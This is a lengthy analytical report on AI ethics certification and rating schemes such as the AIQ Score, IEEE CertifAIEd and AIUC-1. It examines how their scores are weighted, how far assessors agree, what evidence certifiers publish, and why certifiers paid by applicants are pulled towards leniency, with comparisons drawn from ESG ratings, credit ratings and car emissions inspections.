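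The scale of 0 to 200 has six bands, from "Nascent" at the bottom to "Leading" at 160 and above. A company can qualify for certification with a score of 115 or more. AIQA reviews the weights every year and may adjust them for particular sectors.

Chase Malackowski told Shashoua that the method has no "black box" and that AIQA could reproduce an old rating by running the same model again. Ocean Tomo, however, calls the 250 data points "proprietary". AIQA may be able to repeat its own calculation, but an investor can't check it without knowing what the data points are.

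### What a total can hide

In an invented example, an assessment scores two firms on five dimensions worth 40 points each. Firm A scores 40 on four of them and 0 on the fifth, while Firm B does well on all five, scoring 32 on each. Both get 160 in total. If the fifth dimension is responding to incidents, nobody at A may know what to do when a hospital's software starts ranking patients wrongly.

With a minimum score of 20 points on each dimension, A would fail and B would pass. Defra's *Scoring & Implementation*, guidance from the British environment department on assessing organisations across 17 dimensions, has a stricter rule. An organisation reaches a level on a dimension only if it meets every criterion for that level and all the levels below. This stops strengths from hiding gaps, but one trivial gap can hold back an organisation that does everything else well. IEEE's method has something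 similar to a minimum, because assessors look for critical findings as well as giving a score from 1 to 5.

Different weights can change the ranking too. The next table applies the AIQ Score's weights to the same two firms. B stays at 160 because it earns 80% of the marks on every dimension, while A's total depends on which dimension it scores zero on.

| Dimension where A scores zero | Weight | A's total | B's total | Higher score |
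|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic alignment | 20% | 160 | 160 | Tie |
| Governance and accountability | 30% | 140 | 160 | B |
| Technical robustness | 25% | 150 | 160 | B |
| Responsible AI and compliance | 15% | 170 | 160 | A |
| Adaptability and education | 10% | 180 | 160 | A |

These totals are correct if the score is a simple weighted sum with no minimum for any dimension. Ocean Tomo doesn't mention a minimum in its account. If there isn't one, a company that scored zero for responsible AI and compliance could still total 170, far above the threshold for certification and inside the "Leading" band, which Ocean Tomo describes as "industry-leading practices across all dimensions".

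A company with such uneven results would be rare, partly because the dimensions overlap. For example, bias audits count towards technical robustness, while bias mitigation counts towards responsible AI. Smaller gaps are more likely, and the total also hides those. AIQA could avoid this by publishing the five results next to the total.

### A mean of 100

According to Chase Malackowski, the score has a mean of 100, like an IQ. The publisher of an IQ test gives it to a large sample of people, called the reference population, and adjusts the scale so that their average is 100. Without a reference population, a company that scores 100 knows only that it got half the available points, not whether it is better or worse than average.

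Shashoua's article, the launch announcement and Ocean Tomo's account do not identify a reference population for the AIQ Score or give the size of one. By contrast, ISS's *Governance QualityScore*, an older rating of corporate governance, covers thousands of companies and places them in deciles, from 1 for the lowest risk to 10 for the highest. An investor can at least see that a score of 1 is based on a comparison with many other companies.

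A score's meaning depends on which companies are in the comparison group. Companies that volunteer for a rating probably govern AI better than most, so an average score among them would be more impressive than an average score among all listed companies. AIQA compares companies only within their own industry, whatever their size, so each industry needs its own group. Vedder was the first law firm to sign up, so when AIQA Global (2026) announced the firm's assessment in April, AIQA had no other law firms to compare it with, unless it had scored some from public information.

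The mean is also hard to reconcile with the bands. Ocean Tomo describes companies just below 100 as having "significant gaps" and those just above it as having mature governance. If 100 is the average, roughly half of all companies should have mature governance. But the same article reports that only 25% of organisations have fully implemented an AI governance programme. Either the reference group is much better governed than the average company, or the bands are generous, or the mean isn't 100.

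AIQA sets its certification threshold at 115. On most IQ tests, about one person in six scores 115 or more, but AIQA doesn't say how widely its own scores are spread, so its threshold could be hard to reach or one that most applicants meet.

### Documents, controls and behaviour

The evidence an assessor uses matters at least as much as how the score is calculated. The assessor can examine documents, records of controls in operation, or the AI system's behavior. An assessor who examines only one of these can miss problems that another would reveal.

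The hospital's vendor might have a document that assigns someone to investigate unfair rankings. An assessor can check the document quickly, and writing it may have forced the vendor to decide whose job this is. But the person it names may not have time for the job, or may not know about it.

A record of a control working is better evidence. It might show that a nurse reported a strange ranking, an engineer found the cause and the vendor corrected it. The assessor learns more by choosing cases at random than by reading the ones the vendor picked. Even then, the record covers only problems that somebody reported. If nobody noticed that the software consistently ranked patients who speak little English too low, the vendor could handle every complaint well and still leave that problem uncorrected.

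To find that pattern, an assessor could run the software on past cases in which doctors had already established how urgent each patient was, and compare error rates across patient groups. This test comes closest to answering the hospital's question about fairness, but it can miss rare failures or problems that appear only with the hospital's own patients. Testing the software alone can't show whether busy staff will follow a bad ranking without thinking, or whether the vendor would notice if the results got worse next year.

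CertifAIEd uses a mixture of evidence. For confidence in a system's behaviour, the transparency specification requires accuracy figures, logs of inputs and outcomes, audit reports and a user manual. It sets no minimum accuracy, so the assessor has to decide whether the figures are good enough. Wiener Stadtwerke's evidence included organisation charts, minutes of meetings, strategy papers and technical documentation. Schabus's slides for a policy forum, published by Digital Austria (2022), also list the results of data analysis. His article doesn't mention the experts testing the sorter on their own emails. IEEE describes its product certification as an assessment of "ethics governance" during design and implementation, which is narrower than the word "product" suggests.

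The AIQ Score reflects the behaviour of any one system less directly. Chase Malackowski said that AIQA tries to grade how ready a company is to adopt AI as it changes, rather than whether it has the latest technology. The technical robustness component includes model validation and security tests, but it accounts for only a quarter of the total. The gap extends beyond these two sellers. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which proposes its own assessment framework, found that few existing resources for evaluating AI cover both how an organisation develops a system and the outcomes the system produces.

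### Changes after the assessment

All of this evidence describes the past, and an update to the model or a new use can make it out of date. For example, the hospital might start using the software for children when the vendor tested it only on adults. The test results could then be wrong even though nobody has broken a rule or edited a document.

The system can also change during the assessment. Digicust, a software company, reported that its CertifAIEd-based assessment by the testing company TÜV SÜD took about a year and ended in summer 2024. Unless a company freezes its product for that long, evidence from the first months may describe an earlier version.

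IEEE's specification acknowledges that a certification can "drift from contemporary realities" unless IEEE keeps updating the criteria. It also requires companies to tell users regularly about changes in a product's behaviour, though this helps only if the company notices the changes. Defra's guidance goes further and calls for a full reassessment every quarter, with extra ones after significant advances in AI.

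An AIQ Score also describes only one point in time, although AIQA's principles for AI assurance, published a month after the launch, include "Continuously Updated". A customer therefore needs to know the score's date, and a hospital with certified software needs to know which version the assessor examined.

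## What evidence certifiers publish that their marks mean something

Certifiers could give customers a reason to believe their results by publishing how many applicants they refuse, how often their assessors agree, or whether certified systems go on to cause fewer problems. IEEE, the Responsible AI Institute, AIQA Global, TrustArc, Nemko, the Alliance for Audited Media (AAM), AIUC and the bodies that certify to ISO/IEC 42001 publish a fair amount about their criteria and procedures, but a search of their public material found none of these three kinds of evidence.

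### What a mark would have to show

Suppose the vendor of the hospital's patient-ranking software displays a mark for fair AI. The hospital would first want to know whether the criteria cover fairness. If they cover only record-keeping, assessors could apply them perfectly without learning anything about how the software ranks patients.

The result also shouldn't depend on who carried out the assessment. Reliability is the degree to which different assessors, or the same assessor on two occasions, reach the same result on the same case. A scheme owner can measure it by having two assessors judge the same evidence independently.

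Two assessors can agree and both be wrong, so the scheme also needs a test with known answers. The scheme owner could prepare two versions of the software, one that ranks patients well and one with a deliberate bias against patients who speak little English, and see whether assessors give the better version a better result. Organisers test laboratories in a similar way, by sending them samples whose contents the organisers already know.

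Evidence about what happens after certification is the hardest to collect. If a mark is accurate, hospitals with certified software should see fewer unfair rankings than similar hospitals with uncertified software. The hospitals have to be similar because careful vendors are more likely to apply for a mark and would probably have had fewer problems without one. Tests with known answers and studies of later harm both provide validity evidence, meaning evidence that a mark tracks what the certifier claims it does.

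### Agreement beyond chance

The obvious way to measure reliability is to count how often two assessors agree, but this flatters assessors who pass nearly everyone. Cohen's kappa, a statistic named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. In this invented example, two assessors independently review the same 100 chatbots.

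| | B passes | B refuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 84 | 6 | 90 |
| **A refuses** | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The assessors agree on 88 of the 100 chatbots, but each of them passes 90%, so they would agree on most chatbots by chance. If both had picked their 90% at random, on average they would both have passed 81 chatbots (90% of 90) and both refused one, agreeing on 82. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.06 ÷ 0.18, which is 0.33. This means the assessors achieved only a third of the possible improvement over chance agreement.

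B would have passed six of the ten chatbots that A refused, so an applicant that A turned down would have a better than even chance with B.

When refusals are very rare, a handful of disagreements can make kappa low, and if both assessors passed all 100 chatbots, kappa would be undefined because the formula would divide zero by zero. A certifier should therefore publish the table as well as the statistic. For scores such as IEEE's 1 to 5, weighted kappa treats a 3 against a 4 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 against a 5.

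### Rival ratings of the same company

AIQA has competitors, and even if each firm's own assessors agreed, a company could get a high score from one firm and a mediocre one from another. The older market for environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings of companies shows how large such differences can be. In that market, several agencies have also tried for years to put a number on an ethical idea.

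*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ESG ratings of six agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. A correlation of 1 would mean that two agencies' ratings rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. An investor who switched agencies could therefore end up with a different list of highly rated companies.

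Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon attributed 56% of the disagreement to measurement, meaning that agencies used different indicators for the same attribute. In AI, one rater might judge bias by reading a company's policy and another by testing its software. Another 38% came from scope, because some agencies rated attributes that others left out. Only 6% came from the weights that agencies gave to each attribute. The researchers also found that an agency with a good opinion of a company overall tended to mark it higher in individual categories.

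The AIQ Score's weights are public, but its 250 data points are proprietary. If AI ratings resemble ESG ratings, the weights that outsiders can see are the part of the method that causes the least disagreement between raters. AI raters may agree more than ESG agencies do, since AI governance is a narrower subject than everything from pollution to workers' rights. Checking this would require ratings of the same companies from several firms. The comparison would show whether the raters disagreed, but not which of them was right.

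### The value of a badge

A badge is useful to a customer if badge holders are more likely than applicants in general to meet the criteria. How much more likely depends mainly on how many companies the assessor passes that don't meet them. Suppose 1,000 companies apply, of which 700 actually meet the criteria. A lenient assessor passes 98% of those 700 and 80% of the other 300, while a stricter assessor passes 95% and 20%.

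| | Lenient assessor | Stricter assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Sound companies that pass | 686 of 700 | 665 of 700 |
| Unsound companies that pass | 240 of 300 | 60 of 300 |
| Badge holders | 926 | 725 |
| Share of badge holders that are sound | 74% | 92% |

A customer who picked an applicant at random would get a sound company 70% of the time. The lenient assessor's badge raises this to 74%, which is hardly worth paying for. The stricter assessor's badge raises it to 92%, but that assessor wrongly refuses 35 sound companies, compared with 14 for the lenient one.

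The lenient assessor in this example passes almost 93% of applicants, so a published pass rate would be a useful warning. But it wouldn't be conclusive, because the stricter assessor would have the same pass rate if about 97% of its applicants were sound. To tell the two apart, a customer needs to know how many *unsound* applicants pass. The certifier can find that out only by giving its assessors cases with known faults or by re-examining companies that have already passed.

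A high pass rate can also have a good explanation. In Limebear, in *What is AIUC-1 and why it matters for enterprise AI trust*, a guide from the voice AI company ElevenLabs, certification starts with a search for gaps, and the company closes them before the tests and the final audit. Most companies that get as far as the audit should pass it. A more informative figure would be how many companies began the process, how many finished it and what they had to fix on the way. (Refusals are rare for commercial reasons too.)

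### What the certifiers publish

The next table applies the same six questions to each offer. "None found" means a search of the seller's public material turned up nothing. The seller may have the information privately or have published it somewhere less obvious.

| Offer | Full criteria public | Pass and refusal rates | Assessor agreement | Outcome study | Assessment reports public | Withdrawals public |
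|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE CertifAIEd | Partly | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| Responsible AI Institute | Summary only | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| AIQ Score | Dimensions and weights only | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| TrustArc Responsible AI | Link to the standard | None found | None found | None found | None found | Current status only |
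| Nemko AI Trust Mark | Headings only | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| AAM Ethical AI | Compliance guide | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| AIUC-1 | Requirements online | None found | None found | None found | None found | None found |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | On sale | None found | None found | None found | None found | No central list found |

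The certifiers differ most in how much of their criteria outsiders can read. AIUC-1 is among the more open. Limebear counts 51 requirements and 130 controls, half of them mandatory and half dependent on what the agent does, and refers readers to AIUC's website for how to meet each requirement. TrustArc's *TRUSTe Data Privacy Certification Standards* links to the company's Responsible AI standard. ISO sells its standards, including ISO/IEC 42006, which sets the rules for bodies that certify AI management systems and costs 159 Swiss francs (ISO, 2025). Readers can see those rules for free in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form to which NABCB, India's accreditation body, has added them in red.

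The Responsible AI Institute tends to publish totals for its controls and standards. In April 2025 the institute advertised more than 1,100 controls and 17 standards and guidelines (Responsible AI Institute, 2025), and it now advertises more than 1,700 controls. A longer list may cover more risks, but a hospital needs to know which controls apply to its software and what counts as meeting them. In an older FAQ, the institute promised non-members the final methods of its RAISE Benchmarks, a set of tools for checking AI policies, hallucinations and vendors. That is a real commitment to openness, but it covers tools that companies can use on themselves, not the method for awarding badges.

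The same FAQ rates a company's own assessment "low-trust", a second party's "medium-trust" and an accredited third party's audit "high-trust". The ranking is plausible, since an outsider has less reason to be lenient. But it reflects only how independent the assessors are, and independence alone doesn't ensure that two assessors would reach the same result.

Public registers are more common than any of the evidence in the table, and they help catch companies that display a mark they never earned. Alliance for Audited Media's *Ethical AI Certification* points to an "Assurance List" of audited and certified companies. Customers can also find AIUC-1 entries such as the Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Fieldguide, Inc*, a company that makes software for auditors. TrustArc's *Assurance Program Governance Standards* (2023) goes a little further by requiring each participant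 to link to a page, hosted by TrustArc, that confirms its status and the scope of its certificate. TrustArc also randomly checks websites that show its seal and can end a certification immediately for a serious breach.

If a company disappears from a certifier's register, customers can't tell whether it failed a review, stopped paying or chose another scheme. A public list of withdrawals, with a date and short reason for each, would tell them and would also show that the certifier is willing to withdraw a mark.

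### Test results that stay private

AIUC-1 can involve extensive testing without the results reaching the public. Limebear's guide reports that ElevenLabs' agents went through 5,835 technical tests in 14 risk categories, "demonstrating robustness for enterprise deployment", but gives no pass rate. An agent that failed 1% of the tests would have failed about 58, and a customer would want to know whether those failures were rude answers or leaks of personal data.

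According to Limebear, the standard produces pass and fail rates for each category, and the certified company gets a report with a full breakdown. A large customer can ask for the report before signing a contract, but a member of the public talking to the agent on the phone doesn't have that leverage.

In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser notes that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the vendor chooses which agent to certify and which tools and data to include. He advises customers to find out exactly which agent, model versions and data flows the audit covered, and to request the latest quarterly results. He also warns that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and harm to society. A customer who hears about thousands of tests could therefore wrongly assume that they covered every part of the standard.

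Certifiers worry about exposing their clients' secrets, but they can show what a report contains without naming a client. HITRUST, an American organisation that certifies information security, has published a sample *AI Security, 1-year (ai1) Certification Report* (2025) for an invented company called Chinstrap Penguin. The 19-page sample has sections on the scope of the assessment, the use of other assessors' work and the summary results, so customers who read it at least know what to expect from a real report.

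### Scores that outsiders can recompute

Chase Malackowski promises that AIQA can reproduce its old ratings. Doing so would show that its calculation is consistent, but not that two analysts who collected the evidence separately would enter the same answers into the model.

AIQA's *Chicago Principles for Independent AI Assurance* require assurance to be measurable, auditable, comparable and accountable, among other things. According to Shashoua, James Malackowski wants anyone who relies on an assurance provider to judge it by these principles. To judge AIQA by them, an investor would need the data points, the answers for at least one company and some measure of how far analysts agree.

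Other ratings show that publishing this kind of detail is possible. Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), part of a public comparison of AI companies, gives the criteria, the weights and each company's marks. On decision-making, Anthropic received 25%, 0%, 75% and 75% for four equally weighted criteria, which average out at the published 44%. The published scores for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI also match their marks. Readers who would give less weight to having a management-level risk committee can recalculate the scores. But checking the judgement that a company deserved 75% rather than 50% for a criterion would take a second rater and a measure of agreement between the raters, such as kappa.

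The AI Pluralism Index, an academic measure of how far affected people can influence AI, addresses a different problem, missing evidence. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) describes a method that reports one score based on everything the index looks for, a second based only on the items raters could establish, and the share of items they could establish. If a company were checked for ten equally weighted practices, and public evidence showed that it followed four, didn't follow two, and left the other four unclear, it would score 40% on the first measure and 67% on the second, with 60% coverage. AIQA plans to rate listed companies from their public disclosures, and investors would learn more from figures like these than from a single total.

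AIQA also has no equivalent of the patent records behind James Malackowski's earlier ratings. According to AIQA Global, the patent ratings he helped create at Ocean Tomo used renewal and citation records from the US Patent Office. Patent owners have to pay to renew, so a renewal shows that somebody thought the patent was still worth money. The AIQ Score uses "standards-based metrics in place of patent renewal data". AIQA points out that a share index based on the patent ratings beat the S&P 500, but that is evidence about patents. An equivalent for AI governance would be a record of incidents, lawsuits or insurance claims to compare with the scores.

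### An outcome figure from information security

HITRUST publishes an outcome measure, the share of its certified environments that did not report a security breach. An environment is the set of systems that a certificate covers. HITRUST's *Trust Report 2026* (2026) puts this share at 99.62% for 2025, up from 99.41% the year before. HITRUST attributes the result to prescriptive requirements that it updates as attackers change their methods.

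HITRUST also explains how it learns of breaches, which makes the figure easier to assess. Certified organisations must report breaches under their contracts, and HITRUST monitors public sources for any they leave out. Its most demanding certificate, which accounts for about two-thirds of active certificates, lasts two years, and after the first year an outside assessor must also ask about breaches. Some breaches will still go unnoticed or unreported despite these checks.

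HITRUST's comparison with other companies is much weaker. It compares its breach rate of 0.38% with surveys in which 40% or more of companies had suffered a breach. One of them, a British government survey, counted attacks as well as breaches. Another covered only companies with revenue above $1 billion. The surveys also count incidents anywhere in a company, while HITRUST counts only those in the certified environment, which may be a single well-protected platform. And organisations that apply for a demanding security certificate probably already had better security than average.

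HITRUST also checked the 50 largest healthcare breaches reported to the US health department in 2025 and found that none had occurred in a certified environment. This is better evidence because it starts from known failures. Its strength depends on how much of the country's health data is in certified environments. If the share were 2%, one of the 50 breaches would be expected to occur there on average even if certification made no difference, so finding none would be unremarkable.

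A more convincing study would compare organisations that barely passed with ones that barely failed, since the two groups should be alike in most other ways. HITRUST is well placed to run one because it reviews every assessment centrally. Its breach figure covers all its certificates, including ones with no AI requirements, and a security breach is a different kind of failure from an unfair decision. But HITRUST has named an event its certificate is supposed to prevent and counted how often it happens, and an AI ethics certifier could do the same.

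### Early testing of an assessment method

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* describes an assessment method that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University designed and tried out. An assessor interviews a range of people, from the AI project's leaders to its users and the people it affects, and collects data, code and documents. The assessor then grades the process and the results of each part of the work separately, on a four-step scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading". The system as a whole also gets one of four grades, including one for companies that don't give the assessor enough access.

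The researchers tried the method on two real systems. They interviewed four employees of a large private firm about a tool for tagging business documents, which the firm had already abandoned, and seven people at a public agency about a tool for allocating housing assistance, which the agency was still testing. They also gave six experts in AI auditing and governance a ten-minute presentation each on the method and asked what they thought of it.

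The interviews revealed two problems that checking the software's accuracy alone would have missed. The document tool existed partly because managers wanted to show they were doing something with AI, and one team member described it as "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user wanted to know how the tool was affecting people but had no way to find out. Most of the experts found the method sound and expected professionals to learn it easily, though three thought assessors' differing skills and inconsistent judgements could lead to errors.

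This evidence is modest, and the paper describes it as exploratory. The researchers carried out the pilot assessments themselves and used the first set of interviews to design the grading scale, so only the housing tool was a fresh test of the scale. They did not collect data on how either system performed, so they tested the process half of the method much more than the results half. The pilots also had no comparison group, and the researchers accept that a less structured audit might have found similar problems. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance services, sponsors the Carnegie Mellon centre that helped fund the work.

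The paper also describes a proper test of effectiveness, in which researchers would randomly assign organisations to use the method or not, help them act on the recommendations and follow their systems over several years. That is a lot to ask of a new method, and most rivals have done less. In an earlier review that the paper cites, about two-thirds of responsible AI tools came without even suggestive evidence that they were usable or effective.

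### Whether a process certificate needs outcome evidence

Certifiers can reasonably reply that a process standard isn't meant to predict outcomes. An auditor who certifies that a vendor investigates unfair rankings has not promised that the rankings are fair. ERM CVS tells prospective clients that ISO/IEC 42001 certification doesn't guarantee how an AI system performs, and AIQA gives no assurance about future risks. The Carnegie Mellon researchers likewise relied on the widely accepted view that better processes lead to better systems, and did not try to prove it.

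Outcome studies would also be difficult for most of these schemes. Suppose one AI system in 100 causes a serious incident each year and certification halves the risk. Among 200 certified systems, there would be an average of one incident a year instead of two, a difference that could easily be due to chance. AAM certified its first publisher only in September 2026, so it could not have produced a meaningful study by the end of the year.

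But this reply doesn't explain why data on assessor agreement is missing too. A certificate that a process exists is worth little if another auditor would have decided that it didn't. IEEE could give two assessors the same few dozen files and publish how often they agreed within months, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. This would take up the second assessor's time, and the results might be embarrassing.

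The reply also fits some sellers' marketing better than others'. Nemko Digital describes its mark as "independent verification that your AI systems meet the highest standards of safety" and says it "verifies that AI systems are reliable", although its assessors do not test the model's accuracy. Both claims are about systems, but the assessment mainly concerns how the company develops them, which a reader learns only from the list of exclusions further down the same page.

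TrustArc lists "Valid and Reliable" as one of the pillars of its certification and says that it "ensures AI systems perform consistently and accurately over time". This could be read charitably as the aim of the criteria, since the neighbouring pillars describe what companies must do. IEEE is more careful, writing that ethical assessment "helps prevent algorithmic bias, privacy violations, and harmful unintended outcomes". This may well be true, because an assessor's questions can lead a company to find and fix a bias. But it is still a claim about outcomes, which IEEE could support by publishing what its assessments have found and what the companies changed as a result.

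AIQA's disclaimer is hard to reconcile with one of its main reasons for selling the score. In its launch announcement, AIQA argued that insurers lack data for pricing AI risks and offered the AIQ Score to fill that gap. An insurer setting a premium needs to know whether companies with high scores make fewer or smaller claims.

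## Why certifiers paid by applicants tend to be lenient

Insurers, investors and hospitals want accurate assessments, but the applicant usually pays for the assessment and chooses the certifier. If hospitals had to pay instead, each would wait for another to buy a vendor's result and share it. The vendor is willing to pay because it gains directly from the certification mark. But it pays in the hope of passing, so a certifier that refuses many vendors may lose customers.

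This would matter less if buyers could tell which certifiers are strict, because vendors would then want those certifiers' marks. Two studies of the public give some reason to doubt that people can tell.

### How people read AI labels

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people in Switzerland, a sample matched to the census by age and gender. Each person picked one low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and one high-stakes use, such as approving a loan or diagnosing an illness, and rated their trust in each from 0 to 100. The researchers then showed them the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss mark, and asked them to rate both again as if the AI had earned the label.

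After people saw the label, average trust rose more in the high-stakes cases (from 49 to 58) than in the everyday ones (from 67 to 73). Willingness to use the AI also rose, by 8 points in the high-stakes cases and 5 in the everyday ones. The effect sizes (Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations) ranged from 0.27 to 0.51, or small to medium. The survey had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without seeing a label, so some of the increase may come from people guessing what the researchers hoped to find.

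The researchers also interviewed 12 people about the label's four headings. Eleven said "security" covered what they expected, but only two said the same of "fair user interaction", which includes equal treatment of users. Some warned that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Interviewees also wanted auditors to have no financial ties to the companies they audit, which would rule out most sellers of certification.

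Scharowski and colleagues tested only one label, so they can't say how people would react to a weaker one. But respondents trusted the AI more without learning how accurate it was or how many applicants the label's auditors had refused. A lax scheme with the same four headings would probably have had a similar effect.

In the second study, *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, Blösser and Weihrauch asked whom people would want as a certifier. They recruited 404 people in Britain and gave each person one type of certifier to judge. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they would approve of having it certify eight uses of AI, including social housing, policing, medical images and mortgages.

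| Certifier | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government did significantly better than the bottom two, commercial certifiers and companies that vouch for themselves, mainly because of the questions on health and safety. The gap between those two was far too small to be meaningful, so on this evidence a commercial certifier gains little public approval by being independent. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference between the two. Participants had also read that every certifier would apply the same international standards, which may have made the certifiers seem more alike than they are.

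Professional buyers know more than the public. A hospital's purchasing team can read the criteria and ask for the assessment report. But certifiers don't publish refusal rates or figures on how often their assessors agree, so even an expert would struggle to rank them by strictness.

### What a certifier gains by passing a weak applicant

A certifier that passes a weak applicant keeps a paying client but takes the risk that somebody will find out. Financially, passing the applicant is worthwhile when:

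revenue kept > chance of exposure × loss if exposed

In a hypothetical example, a client pays a certifier $60,000 in fees over three years, and a scandal would cost the certifier $1 million in lost business. The expected loss equals the fees when the chance of a scandal is 6%. At 3%, the expected loss is only $30,000, so the certifier gains by passing the applicant. At 10%, it is $100,000, so the certifier should refuse.

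The chance of exposure may well be below 6%, because it requires several things to happen. For the hospital's patient-ranking software, there might be a 20% chance that it causes a serious problem, a 50% chance that anyone investigates, and a 30% chance that the investigation shows the assessor should have noticed. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of exposure.

The break-even point moves with the amount at stake on each side:

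| Situation | Revenue at stake | Loss if exposed | Break-even chance of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A refusal costs the certifier all the fees | $60,000 | $1 million | 6% |
| The client pays half the fees before the decision | $30,000 | $1 million | 3% |
| The client also buys $90,000 of other services | $150,000 | $1 million | 15% |
| The certifier has a large business to protect | $60,000 | $50 million | 0.12% |

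The second row is closer to how a management-system certificate works. The certifier can charge for the first audit whatever the result, but only a client that passes will need surveillance audits in later years. Profit would be a better measure than revenue, since a certifier that refuses to certify a client also saves the cost of the later audits.

Few certifiers would make this calculation deliberately. The pressure is more likely to affect close decisions, such as whether a complaints form really lets patients challenge a ranking. A certifier can also tell the applicant to fix the problem and come back, which keeps the client and improves the software, but the certifier is then tempted to accept a poor fix.

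A certifier can also lose its reputation only once, so passing many weak applicants can be profitable even when passing one is not. If each applicant pays $60,000, each weak pass has a 10% chance of being exposed, and exposure costs the certifier $1 million, then passing one weak applicant brings in $60,000 against an expected loss of $100,000. Passing twenty brings in $1.2 million. The chance that at least one is exposed is about 88%, but if the loss is still $1 million, the expected loss is only about $880,000. In practice, a certifier caught after twenty bad decisions would probably lose more than one caught after a single mistake, which would reduce or remove the gain.

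Economists have derived a similar rule for credit rating agencies, which rate the risk that a borrower will default. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models an agency that privately learns whether an investment looks good or bad. The company selling the investment pays only if it publishes the rating, and it has no reason to publish a bad one. If the agency gives a bad investment a good rating and the investment defaults, investors ignore the agency's ratings from then on. The agency therefore inflates the rating when its fee exceeds the chance of a default multiplied by the future profits it would lose.

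In this model, agencies are more likely to inflate ratings when more investors take them at face value, when the client is large or returns often, and in boom times, when failures are rarer. The model also assumes that after a default, investors can always tell whether the agency lied, an assumption the economists call "somewhat extreme". It would be even more extreme for AI, since patients may never learn that software ranked them unfairly.

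### Certification shopping

An applicant that is refused can go to another certifier, or it can start with the one it expects to be easiest. This is called certification shopping, and it can make a mark less reliable even if every assessor is honest.

The stricter assessor in the earlier example passed 95% of 700 sound companies and 20% of 300 unsound ones. The next table shows the results if every company it refuses applies to a second, equally strict assessor, and those refused again apply to a third.

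| Attempts allowed | Sound companies with a badge | Unsound companies with a badge | Share of badge holders that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 665 | 60 | 92% |
| Two | 698 | 108 | 87% |
| Three | 700 | 146 | 83% |

The number of unsound companies with a badge has more than doubled, even though no assessor has lowered its standards. An unsound company's chance of getting one rises from 20% to 49%, while a sound company gains little from trying again because its chance was already 95%. These figures hold only if the assessors make their mistakes independently. If a fault is so obvious that every assessor would spot it, applying to more of them won't help.

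Weak companies also gain the most from an easy badge. Suppose a strict badge costs $60,000 in fees, an easy one costs $10,000, and a weak company would have to spend another $200,000 on repairs to earn the strict one. The easy badge saves a sound company $50,000 and a weak company $250,000. If customers treat the two badges as equal, even the sound company has a reason to take the cheaper one, and the strict certifier loses sound clients as well as weak ones.

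Companies also have good reasons to compare certifiers, such as price, speed and knowledge of their industry. But AI certifiers offer many different badges based on much the same documents, so a company that fails one assessment can switch to another scheme. If an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor turns it down, it can still answer the sixteen questions on CAGA's form.

More competition can therefore make matters worse. In the credit rating model, one honest agency is better for the market than two, because a second agency gives the seller another chance to get a good rating and hide a bad one. The published version, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2012), keeps the conclusion that competition can reduce efficiency. But Bolton and colleagues also find that two honest agencies are better than a single one that inflates its ratings, so the model doesn't justify giving one certifier a monopoly.

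### Car inspections in New York

Leniency among AI certifiers is hard to measure because nobody knows which applicants should have failed. It is much easier to measure in car inspections. New York State licenses garages and other private businesses to test vehicle emissions, and customers choose where to go. The state fixes the price, so stations can't compete by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010 in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*.

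After allowing for differences in the cars and their neighbourhoods, the researchers found that each extra rival within 0.2 miles was associated with a 0.09 percentage point rise in a station's pass rate. Since only 7% of cars failed, that amounts to roughly one in every hundred cars that should have failed. The first rival seems to have had about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimate that cars would have failed at least 39,000 more tests over the four years if no station had had a rival that close.

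Several comparisons suggest that busy areas had higher pass rates because stations were competing for customers, though there might be other reasons. Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other stations were nearby. Nor did stations become more lenient with luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch. The effect appeared in cars built before 2001, which mechanics could more easily get through the test by clearing stored fault codes. It almost disappeared in newer cars, for which the state had a tighter rule. New stations also responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones did. Bennett and colleagues caution that they can't prove cause and effect, because the number of rivals in an area isn't random.

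Stations could earn more from servicing and repairs than from the test fee. The fee was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, while servicing and repairs for a typical family car could cost more than $2,000 a year. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same station the next year, so a station that failed a car risked losing the repair work as well as the test fee, as in the third row of the payoff table.

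Stations remained lenient even though the state audited them. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, including at least one at every station, and it revoked 66 licences and suspended 109 as a result of the audits and customers' complaints.

Discretion also matters near the pass mark. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, found that the distribution of vehicle emissions results dropped abruptly at the legal limit. When the state tightened its standards, more than half of the cars newly at risk of failing passed immediately. A rule change doesn't itself make cars cleaner, so the inspectors probably influenced the results.

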